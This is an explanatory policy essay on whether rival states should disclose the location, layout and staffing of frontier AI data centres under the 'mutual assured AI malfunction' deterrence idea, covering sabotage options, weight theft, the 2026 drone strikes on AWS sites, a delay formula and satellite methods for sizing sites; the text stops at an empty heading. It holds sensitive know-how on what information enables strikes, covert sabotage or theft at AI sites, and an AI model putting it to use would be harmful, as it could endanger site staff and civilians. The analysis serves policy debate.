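# Disclosing the location and layout of AI sites to rivals while guarding against theft

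## Why rivals would need to find AI sites, and why details of them are kept secret

Companies build the most capable AI systems in data centres, large buildings that hold many thousands of specialised chips. Since 2025 some strategists have argued that great powers can deter each other from a dangerous bid for AI supremacy by threatening to sabotage the sites involved. For such a threat to work, each government must know where the other's leading AI projects are and be able to disable them. The people who guard those projects against spies and thieves, however, want outsiders to know as little as possible about where a site is, what it looks like inside and who works there. Anyone drafting an agreement between rivals about such sites must therefore choose which facts each side discloses, who may see them, and how the recipient must protect them.

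### Chips in buildings, models in files

An AI project depends on two assets, and compute, the processing power of AI chips, is by far the harder one to move. "Frontier compute" means the large clusters of chips on which developers train and run the most capable models. In training, the chips pass huge amounts of text and other data through a model and adjust its internal numbers step by step until its answers improve. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results over very fast links, which are easiest to build inside one building or campus. Developers can split the work between distant sites, but doing so is slower and takes more effort. Power and cooling also favour concentration, because a large cluster needs a heavy electricity supply and gives off a lot of heat.

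Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) observed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that most AI compute sits in large data centres. They also treated compute as the most robust guide to what an AI can do, citing analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. A rival who knows where the big clusters are therefore has a fair idea of where the most capable models can come from. The rival can't be certain, because a developer with better methods gets more out of the same chips, and a correlation across many models is weak evidence about any single project.

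The asset that moves easily is the set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards without the developer's knowledge. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. Once someone posts the weights on the internet, nobody can withdraw them.

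A government that wants to stop a rival's AI project will look chiefly for buildings, because a missile can wreck a cluster but cannot delete a model that has copies elsewhere. A thief will look for any place or person with access to a copy. This difference gives disclosure a chance of working, since telling a rival where a cluster is does not hand over the model inside it. But the two targets overlap while a cluster trains or runs a model, because the weights are then in the same building as the chips.

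### Sabotage as prevention

The idea of keeping AI projects open to sabotage comes from the same paper, by Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In March 2025 they proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals answer any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

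Their reasoning starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think the most likely route to it is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and each generation designs the next. In their example, a single AI does world-class research at about 100 times human pace, and its owner then copies it 10,000 times. Even if research sped up only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A rival that attempts this may keep control of the result and gain a monopoly on power, or it may lose control and endanger everyone. Both possibilities give other states a motive to disable the project before it finishes, by means ranging from espionage and covert tampering to missile strikes.

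The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side holds back because the other would retaliate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, stressed that under MAIM a state instead acts first, against a project it sees as an imminent threat, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme. On this account, the regime therefore does not depend on retaliation or on identifying who carried out an act of sabotage.

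Threatening to prevent a rival's AI project depends more heavily on information than nuclear deterrence does, because a state that threatens to retaliate against cities already knows where they are. To prevent a project, a state must learn that it exists, where it is, and how far along it is while there is still time to act.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that MAIM already describes the situation between AI powers, even without a treaty. In their view, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and burying one is a poor solution. They estimated that building underground could take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. The world's largest supercomputer would be hard to cool underground and even harder to expand later. Rivals could also sabotage the site during the long construction,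 or threaten something else the builder values.

Hendrycks and colleagues still thought the standoff would need to be maintained. They took as their model the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could hope to strike first and survive retaliation. They recommended similar formal understandings that states will not fortify their AI data centres. Even if fortification is impractical, they wrote, rumours of it could be enough to make a rival fear the worst. A promise not to fortify does little to counter such rumours unless the rival can look at the site, and to do that it must first know about the site.

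They added two measures that bear on disclosure more directly:

- **Remote siting.** Governments placed missile silos far from large cities so that an attack on the silos would spare the population. Large AI data centres should likewise stand in remote areas.
- **Transparency into data centres.** A state should be able to tell a destabilising project from a building that merely runs consumer services, and so leave the second kind alone. The threat of sabotage gives it leverage to demand inspections. The paper's precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory. It also floats a more speculative device, an AI inspector that would examine code on the premises and report only whether the site complies.

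This kind of transparency involves much more than disclosing a site's location. A cluster training a dangerous model may look much the same from the outside as one answering customers' questions, so a rival with only a list of locations would know where to attack but not whether it had any reason to.

In their reply of September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that a MAIM framework "keeps rival ASI projects visible and vulnerable to each other" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They were answering, among others, the political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who had warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold, who had pointed to the difficulty of observing a rival's AI work at all. They argued that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers and that MAIM's transparency measures would reduce them. This is a reasonable defence against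 the charge that MAIM creates the dangers. But in making it, they also concede that threats of sabotage are dangerous when rivals have poor information about each other, so the scheme depends heavily on disclosure.

David Abecassis also argued that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections range from months to years. If Abecassis is right, periodic reports on what a site is doing would arrive too late. A list of site locations would go out of date more slowly, because even a hurried developer needs far longer than a few weeks to build a large data centre.

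### What governments have agreed so far

As of early December 2026, there is no vulnerability agreement on AI, meaning an understanding, formal or tacit, that each side leaves its leading AI projects open to being disabled by the other. Hendrycks and his co-authors may be right that data centres are exposed today, but nobody has accepted that exposure.

The nearest official steps, between the United States and China, concern matters other than disclosing AI sites. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported for the Associated Press that after a summit in Washington in September 2026 the two governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents, a dialogue on AI due in November, and a planned memorandum on military crisis communications. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which gave the Chinese account, the dialogue is meant for exchanging views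 on risks and benefits. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans overseeing them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

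Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters story in AsiaOne, 2026). As of 28 November, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The announcements do not cover lists of AI sites, inspections of data centres or leaving projects open to sabotage. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

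### Locks that must stop some intruders and admit others

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, state the difficulty a drafter would face most clearly in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). For mutual sabotage to work, they write, security at the main AI projects must largely be strong enough to keep models from spreading to non-state actors, yet weak enough for countries to see each other's progress and sabotage each other. They leave open whether real projects would end up at that level.

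Barnett and Scher favour an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI work and think a regime of threatened sabotage is too risky. They say the stability of such a regime depends on how well states can see each other's projects, how able they are to sabotage them, and how long the "breakout time" is, meaning the time a state would need to advance in secret beyond the permitted level. Rivals must detect and respond to a breakout within that time. To make this more likely, they suggest early agreements against secrecy, such as a ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines, or a system for tracking where all AI chips are.

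A foreign intelligence service could exploit a weakness in an AI project's defences, and so could a criminal group that found or bought it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang remarked in 2025 that one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone, or in the workplace messaging service Slack, would be enough to spy on the AI projects of most companies. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise called security at most labs "remarkably lax". Rivals could see into each other's projects largely because security was poor. A company that repaired its defences to keep out thieves would also cut off foreign governments' view, and they might take the sudden loss of access as a sign that a hidden project had begun.

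As a compromise, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommended security good enough to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders, but advised against trying to keep out the most capable states. Keeping those states out corresponds roughly to Security Level 5, the top of a scale first set out by the research organisation RAND. They argued that reaching this level could take years of extreme focus and would drive away talent, because at most US AI companies a double-digit percentage of researchers were Chinese nationals, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated location. Rivals would also see it as preparation for a breakout. They worried less about theft by a rival superpower than about the public release of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists are far more likely to use such weapons.

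The ranking of dangers is plausible, but it leaves much unsettled as a basis for an agreement. A defence ministry is unlikely to tolerate losing its best model to its main rival, and stolen weights are only as secure as the rival's own systems. With moderate defences, each side also sees only what its hackers happen to reach.

A host can protect its networks and weights as tightly as it likes and still tell a rival where its data centres are through a declaration, a list of sites and facts about them that one party gives another under an agreement. This can restore the visibility that good security takes away, and a data centre above ground stays exposed to a missile however well its computers resist intrusion. But a declaration cannot by itself restore the less violent forms of sabotage. If the host shuts out the rival's hackers completely, the rival loses those options and is left with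 the missile. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted states to expand their cyberattack options precisely so that they would not have to resort to bombing.

### Which facts, and who receives them

"Details of a site" covers its location, layout and staffing. Layout ranges from the outline of the buildings and the fence, which an aircraft or satellite can photograph, to rooms, cable routes and guard posts. Staffing means who works there, in what role and with what access.

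Operators have different reasons for guarding a site's address, its interior plan and its staff list. An intruder needs the address to begin, and the owner cannot move a data centre once its address is out. A burglar could use an interior plan to find the machines that hold the weights. A spy could use a staff list to choose whom to bribe, befriend or threaten. Hendrycks and his co-authors described a researcher at a US company who makes a return visit to an adversary country, where officials press the researcher to give up confidential ideas before leaving. They also listed well-placed or extorted insiders as possible saboteurs who could tamper with weights or training data. Staff names are therefore useful for sabotage as well as theft, but they don't help a rival locate a building for a missile strike.

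Who receives the information matters just as much. The agreement is supposed to preserve the rival state's ability to disable a project, but that state is also likely to be the most capable thief. Other states have a stake too. In MAIM any rival that feels threatened may act, and Hendrycks and Khoja expected even allies to be gravely concerned if a state began an intelligence recursion. They thought a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. If only Washington and Beijing exchanged information, such governments would have to rely on their own spies. Making the information public would reach journalists and local residents, who have a fair claim to know what stands near them, but it would also reach terrorist groups. Barnett and Scher pointed out that threats of retaliation may have no effect on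 such groups.

An agreement can specify which facts each recipient gets. It might give the rival every location, give other states a shorter list, and withhold staff names from all of them. But it cannot guarantee that recipients will keep the information to themselves. A rival government may lose a declaration to hackers, pass it to an ally, or publish it during a dispute. The host can then change guard schedules or the interior layout, but not the building's location.

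## What a rival must know to threaten a site

The information a government needs to disable a rival's AI project depends on the method it chooses. It needs little more than the coordinates to bomb a data centre, but to corrupt the model inside it also needs someone who knows the machines or works with them. Whoever drafts a declaration must therefore decide which kinds of sabotage it should keep possible.

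### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues arranged the options as an escalation ladder, which a state climbs only as far as it must. The ladder starts with espionage, in which intelligence agencies learn about the rival's project. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with weights or training data, or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, the state can openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on the power plants that supply it, and then physically attack the data centre. The last step is broader hostilities, such as threats against assets unrelated to AI.

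| Step | Location | Layout | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Of some use | Of some use | Names, roles and access are the main need |
| Covert sabotage | Little use alone | Which machines hold and train the model | Who can change it |
| Open cyberattack | Little use alone | Control systems and the network routes to them | Of use for getting in |
| Physical attack | Essential | Outlines of buildings | How many people are present |

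Espionage depends more on people than on places. The researchers who know how far a project has come mostly work in offices. Technicians at a data centre may keep the machines running without knowing what the model can do, so a spy with only the data centre's staff list would miss the best informants.

Hendrycks and his co-authors compared covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Its makers had to know which controllers ran the centrifuges and get the program into a plant with no internet connection. Someone who wanted to spoil a training run would likewise need to know where the project stores the model, who can alter it and which checks might reveal the change. A thief needs nearly all the same knowledge, and an intruder who can alter the weights can usually copy them too. A host therefore has no practical way to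 give a rival the means of covert sabotage without also giving it the means of theft.

The scheme makes some room for theft. In their diagram of the ladder, Hendrycks and colleagues list stolen weights among the covert acts. A reader defended MAIM in a comment on *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an article by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who study AI policy. The reader argued that a state threatens its rivals by being far ahead of them, and that theft narrows the gap. Wildeford and Delaney thought that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A government that can catch up this way has less reason to bomb a rival's sites.

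Stealing weights addresses only the fear that one state will dominate the others. If the fear is that a developer will lose control of its AI, a stolen copy makes matters worse, because a second group can now make the same mistake. Theft also leaves the original project running. A drafter can accept that rivals will keep trying to steal weights, but need not help them.

To carry out an open cyberattack, a rival must know which computers control the site's equipment and how an outsider can reach them. The street address hardly matters. Operators constantly repair flaws and change connections, so a host that disclosed this information could make it worthless within days, which makes it a poor subject for a lasting agreement.

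To attack a site physically, a rival must know where it is, roughly how its buildings are laid out and what surrounds them. The host cannot easily change these facts, and satellites can already photograph much of this. Plans of the interior add little. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, pointed out that data centres rely on exposed cooling and power equipment, so an attacker can disable a site without hitting the rooms that hold the computers. Fences, cameras and controlled entry are meant to stop people on the ground. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) noted that air defences and reinforced buildings are costly and may not hold against sustained attacks by cheap drones.

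Some attacks don't require a list of sites. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later assessment of the MAIM debate, extended the escalation ladder to include assassinating leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes, and a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics across the continental United States. A government could threaten such an explosion without knowing where its rival's clusters were, but few would believe the threat because the rival has nuclear weapons too. Accurate locations allow more limited and more believable threats. The risk of assassination is a good reason to keep researchers' names and homes out of any declaration.

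### Three data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computing power. According to the Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly. AWS said that a drone landing nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from that month, left open whether that drone had narrowly missed the data centre or had another target.

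The drones caused structural damage and cut the power supply, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. At one site, the fire department shut off the mains power and the generators while it fought the fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS divides the data centres in each region into groups, called availability zones, that should not all fail together. In the Emirates, two of the three zones went offline.

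AWS at first expected repairs to take several hours. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that on 30 April AWS said recovery would take several more months, and that its status page still listed 37 disrupted services in the Emirates. In mid-September AWS announced that it had given up on restoring one zone in the Emirates and the whole Bahrain region (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what the backup design could withstand. Not all of that loss dates from 1 March, because Iran claimed further hits on Amazon's Bahrain sites in the following weeks.

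The buildings stayed out of use for at least six months, but work that could run elsewhere stopped only briefly. Within days, delivery and payment companies had moved their services to AWS sites in Europe, Asia and the United States, and the news site EnterpriseAM had restored its pages partly from local files.

Iran needed very little information to do this. Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia noted in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, that the drones can easily hit something as large as a data centre. They thought it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used these sites. Iranian state media said the purpose of the strikes was to find out what part the sites played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. An attacker that wants to inflict losses can act without knowing what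 a site is used for, but a state trying to stop one dangerous AI project needs to know, because it may otherwise wreck a bank's computers and leave the project untouched.

Iran may also have had trouble seeing what it had achieved, as outsiders did. Free satellite images confirmed damage at two Bahrain sites but did not show how bad it was, according to a Bloomberg report that OODA Loop summarised. A government that cannot tell whether it has disabled a site may attack it again unnecessarily.

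The Gulf sites were easier targets than those MAIM is meant to cover. They lay within range of cheap drones, in countries without nuclear weapons, and no report describes them as clusters for training frontier models. The strikes are good evidence that an attacker needs only a site's address to do lasting damage, but weak evidence about whether anyone could reach, or would dare to attack, a defended site inside the United States or China.

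### People on the site

The only fact about staff that a rival needs for a physical attack is how many are on site. Technicians, guards and builders at a commercial data centre are normally civilians. Just Security explained that, under the law of armed conflict, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm. The analysis does not address whether a state may resort to force in the first place, and an agreement on AI sites would not settle that either.

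Occupancy figures let a rival estimate how many people an attack would kill and choose an hour when few are present. For a site with 400 people by day and 40 at night, the rival needs those two numbers, which can be rounded, and the shift times, but no names or job titles. Sites under construction need a separate entry because building crews can far outnumber the people who later run the site. Delaney recommended remote sites partly to reduce deaths, which he thought would also lower the risk of escalation.

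An evacuation warning goes further and lets people leave. In an hour, the host may be able to send a copy of the weights elsewhere, but it cannot move tens of thousands of chips, so the chips would remain a target. The warning also alerts air defences, so an attacker will want to give little notice. For the warning to work, the host must disclose how long each site takes to empty and whom to call at any hour. The two sides also need a way to prove that a message is real, because otherwise a criminal could fake one to clear the guards out of a building.

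An attack can also harm people far from the site. Just Security noted that if hospitals depend on computers there, an attacker must take the foreseeable injuries into account. Outsiders seldom know which services a data centre hosts, but the host could declare whether a site supports critical civilian services. It might then be tempted to shield its most sensitive project by putting such services beside it, so the same agreement would have to require that they be kept apart.

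### How much delay a fuller list buys

The value of knowing more sites can be put into a simple formula. Let *k* be the share of a country's frontier compute at sites the rival knows about, and *p* the probability that an attack disables a known site. On average the attack removes *kp* of the total and leaves 1 − *kp*. If the country's compute then grows by a factor *g* each year, it regains its old level after *t* years, where

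(1 − *kp*) × *g*^*t* = 1, and so *t* = ln(1/(1 − *kp*)) / ln *g*.

With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the results are:

| Share known (*k*) | Compute left if *p* = 0.9 | Years lost if *p* = 0.9 | Years lost if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73% | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 46% | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 2.5 | 0.76 |

When *p* is 0.9, raising the known share of capacity, *k*, from 60 to 90 per cent more than doubles the delay. Learning about the last tenth of capacity adds about 0.7 years, roughly seven times as much as learning about the first tenth. A rival should therefore worry more about one large undeclared site, meaning one wrongly left off the declaration, than about further details of the sites it knows. Knowing more adds much less delay if the rival has poor weapons. Strikability, or how far a rival could disable a project with the knowledge and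 means it has, depends on both *k* and *p*, and a declaration raises only *k*.

These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on how recovery works. The formula assumes that compute regrows in proportion to whatever survived, but new chips come from factories, which the attack has not touched. If deliveries continue exactly as planned, the country regains its old level after ln(1 + *kp*) / ln *g* years, which is 0.47 years for *k* = 0.6 and 0.65 years for *k* = 0.9. The fuller list then adds about two months of delay instead of almost a year. The actual delay probably lies between the two estimates, since chips are useless without a powered building to house them. A rival might also interfere with the supply of chips, which Hendrycks and Khoja thought powerful states could block for months or years. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the first formula would give 1.9 years even for *k*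 = 0.6.

The calculation fails when enough capacity survives to finish the project. Suppose the project needs a fifth of the country's compute. With *k* and *p* both at 0.9, 19 per cent survives, and at 2.5-fold growth the country makes up the missing percentage point in about three weeks. If the project needs only 15 per cent, the attack causes no shortage, and the developer loses only the time it takes to move the work. In practice the surviving chips may be scattered or busy with other tasks, which would add to the delay. Still, a rival needs to know how much compute the dangerous project requires, and a list of addresses does not include that.

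The formula also gives only an average, so it describes a country with many sites better than one with two or three giant ones. If all the compute is on one campus and *p* is 0.9, the attack has a 90% chance of destroying everything and a 10% chance of destroying nothing.

### Why the location of the weights matters less

A rival might also ask for a list of the places that hold the model weights. An attack on one site leaves copies elsewhere intact, so the list quickly becomes less useful to an attacker as the number of copies grows. If there are ten copies in ten places, and an attack destroys each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. If the list omits even one copy, such as a forgotten drive in a safe, an attack on the listed places has no chance of destroying them all.

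AWS customers in the Gulf who had backups elsewhere restored their data, and only data held solely at the damaged sites was permanently lost. AI developers also have good reason to save copies of a model during training, so that they don't lose months of work in a crash. After an attack, they could resume training from the latest copy once they had enough chips.

A thief, by contrast, needs only one copy of the weights and would find the same list extremely useful. Unless an agreement also limits the number of copies, a drafter can leave the location of weights out of the declaration with almost no effect on a rival's ability to strike the sites.

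### Would an attack stop the project?

Wildeford and Delaney doubted that sabotage would achieve enough to deter anyone. In nuclear deterrence, they argued, each side can be nearly certain that retaliation would do terrible damage, but the effect of an attack on an AI project is less certain. The owner can rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the training to another one or spread it over many, and better methods may reduce the need for large central sites. A determined government might also hide its data centres or put them underground. A threat is not very credible if the attacker doubts that the attack would work.

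MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identified a similar condition in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a moratorium on frontier AI, which states would enforce by airstrike if necessary. For enforcement to work, states must be able to see dangerous progress coming, and a successful strike must forestall it.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. A state that raced ahead regardless would have to spend heavily on protecting its sites, which would leave less for research. If it also refused transparency and ignored milder attacks, its rivals would have ample evidence of its intentions. Small early attacks could reveal a rival's limits before anyone used missiles.

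But a threat that only delays a project may not deter a government that expects superintelligence to bring it lasting supremacy. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related point from Iskander Rehman and colleagues, that a state loses its programme just as surely by halting it as by suffering an attack, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. Still, a delay matters a good deal when the race is close. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. With that lead, a ten-month delay would turn the leader into the follower, provided the victim did not do the same to the attacker.

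The Gulf strikes provide evidence for both sides. AWS was still replacing damaged infrastructure six months later, so rebuilding is slow even for one of the richest companies. Its customers moved within days, but a banking app can run on a few ordinary machines almost anywhere. A large training run can move only if another big cluster is free. The objection is therefore weakest while a country has few such clusters, and it gets stronger as the country builds more of them or learns to train across distant sites.

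Delaney later estimated how likely the whole argument was to hold, with China as the attacker and the United States as the leader. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then attack effectively enough to cause a delay of at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements, but they help to show where better information about sites would matter. In the first formula above, with *p* at 0.9, a six-month delay requires the rival to know of only 41 per cent of capacity; if chip deliveries continue as planned, it requires 65 per cent. Much of Delaney's doubt concerns fear of escalation and the will to act, which a list of sites would hardly change.

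## What is already visible from outside

A government that gives a rival a list of its largest AI sites may reveal very little that the rival did not already know. Private researchers have located dozens of these sites, estimated how many chips they hold and worked out roughly when each building started running. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, so a rival probably knows at least as much as the public research shows.

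### How researchers find a site

The most detailed public record comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In November 2026 its database covered 96 AI data centres, whose computers could draw 15.1 gigawatts in all. Cooling and other equipment brought the total to 19.6 gigawatts, above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group's researchers usually start a search with a tip from company announcements, news reports, social media or commercial databases. In one case, a newspaper article alerted them to new Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They found a large area of freshly cleared land in satellite images of the county, and the buildings there matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

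Finding a site without a tip is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concluded that satellite photographs work well for following construction but poorly for finding data centres from scratch. Commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, one set covering all of China would cost more than $140 million, which a government could afford but a research group could not.

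Once analysts have a candidate site, they look for three things that warehouses and factories rarely combine. Rows of fans or cooling towers stand beside the building or on its roof, because modern AI chips give off too much heat for ordinary air conditioning. Long lines of box-shaped diesel generators provide backup power. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States the substation is usually an open yard of metal frames, while in China a building often covers it, leaving only the outgoing cables visible.

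Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to show a fan, but they are frequent enough to date the clearing of land and the completion of roofs. To count fans, analysts buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. Photographs taken before the roof goes on show the foundations, and the Federation thought an analyst could use these to estimate how many rows of racks (the cabinets that hold the chips) the finished hall will contain. A host that wants to keep this part of the layout secret must start hiding it before the building has a roof.

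Images also show when a company's statements are wrong. In April 2025 the Emirati firm Khazna announced that the steel structure of its data centre in Ajman was complete. A photograph taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

### From fans to chips

Almost all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers use. Epoch fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. The estimate then takes one line:

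IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

"IT power" is the electricity available to the computers themselves. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, Epoch AI calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, in which three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts, that flow corresponds to 211.7 megawatts, less than one per cent above Epoch AI's figure.

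Estimating the number of chips from a site's power requires more assumptions. Stargate Abilene is a Texas campus that Oracle runs for OpenAI. Epoch compared six estimates of the total power of each building there, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Dividing by 1.4, Epoch's default allowance for cooling and other losses at such sites, leaves about 105 megawatts for the computers. The Nvidia chips there draw about 1.2 kilowatts each, or about 2.1 kilowatts including each chip's share of the servers and network. Each building therefore holds around 50,000 chips.

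Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would deliver the same performance. Each chip at Abilene counts as about 2.5 H100s, so one building has roughly 126,000 H100-equivalents and eight such buildings have about a million. Epoch's figure for the campus is 1.02 million.

The Omaha result is more accurate than usual. Specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to double what the model predicts. When Epoch compared its results with other evidence, they fell between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value, but it had tuned the model partly on the same data. A further analysis suggested that four in five estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers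 at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size.

A government choosing a target needs only the rough size of each site to decide which to put first, so an error of 40 per cent hardly matters to it, though it does matter to an investor.

### How much is on the map

Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. It reached this figure by comparing the database with estimates of all the AI chips sold. A year earlier, when the database held little more than a dozen sites, the estimate was 15 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

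A short list of giant sites covers more compute than a long list of small ones. The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) included over 500 systems but captured only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of total compute. Since then, companies have built campuses that each hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

Most of the missing compute is probably not deliberately hidden. Epoch leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest, and many data centres under 100 megawatts have never attracted much attention. The 46 per cent is also a world figure, so it cannot be used in the delay formula as the known share of any one country's compute. Coverage is better in the United States, where most of the database's sites are.

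### A Chinese site seen from above

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch of a campus in Inner Mongolia. It shows how much outsiders can learn about a Chinese site without the owner's help, and where they have to guess.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The roofs in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that those buildings probably don't house powerful AI chips. They found dense cooling on four buildings in the other two zones and estimated their combined IT power at 286 megawatts.

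They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. From this they judged that three of the buildings were operating. For the fourth, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in the database, cites a local government notice that builders had filed for final acceptance around 23 September. Allowing three months to install the servers, Epoch expects the building to open in late December.

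The number of chips is much less certain. Cottier and Bye could not see any, so they inferred the type and number from the power capacity and from estimates of what Huawei had sold about four months before each building opened. They estimated that the site has 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The database also scales the site's power down to 170 megawatts, partly because only three buildings are running and partly because a report put rack occupancy in the surrounding district, which photographs cannot show, at about 76 per cent.

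Horinger accounted for about 11 per cent of the 910C chips Huawei had sold. Cottier and Bye searched broadly across China's main data centre regions and thought only two other sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Their search could find only sites that left some trace, and outsiders are unsure how much there is to find. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that, to learn how China is using its compute, the US government needs something like a requirement that cloud companies identify their customers.

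China's official plans are a poor guide to where its AI chips are. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP, cited a national goal of 105 exaflops of AI compute for 2025, but that total doesn't show where the compute is. The state policy "Eastern Data, Western Compute" is supposed to move data centres to the poorer west, but ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* found that it pushed most capacity to the outskirts and industrial districts of rich eastern cities. Anyone relying on the policy would search mostly in the wrong half of the country. Large sheds with heavy power supplies also attract less notice in an industrial district than on open grassland.

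### Why American sites are easier to find

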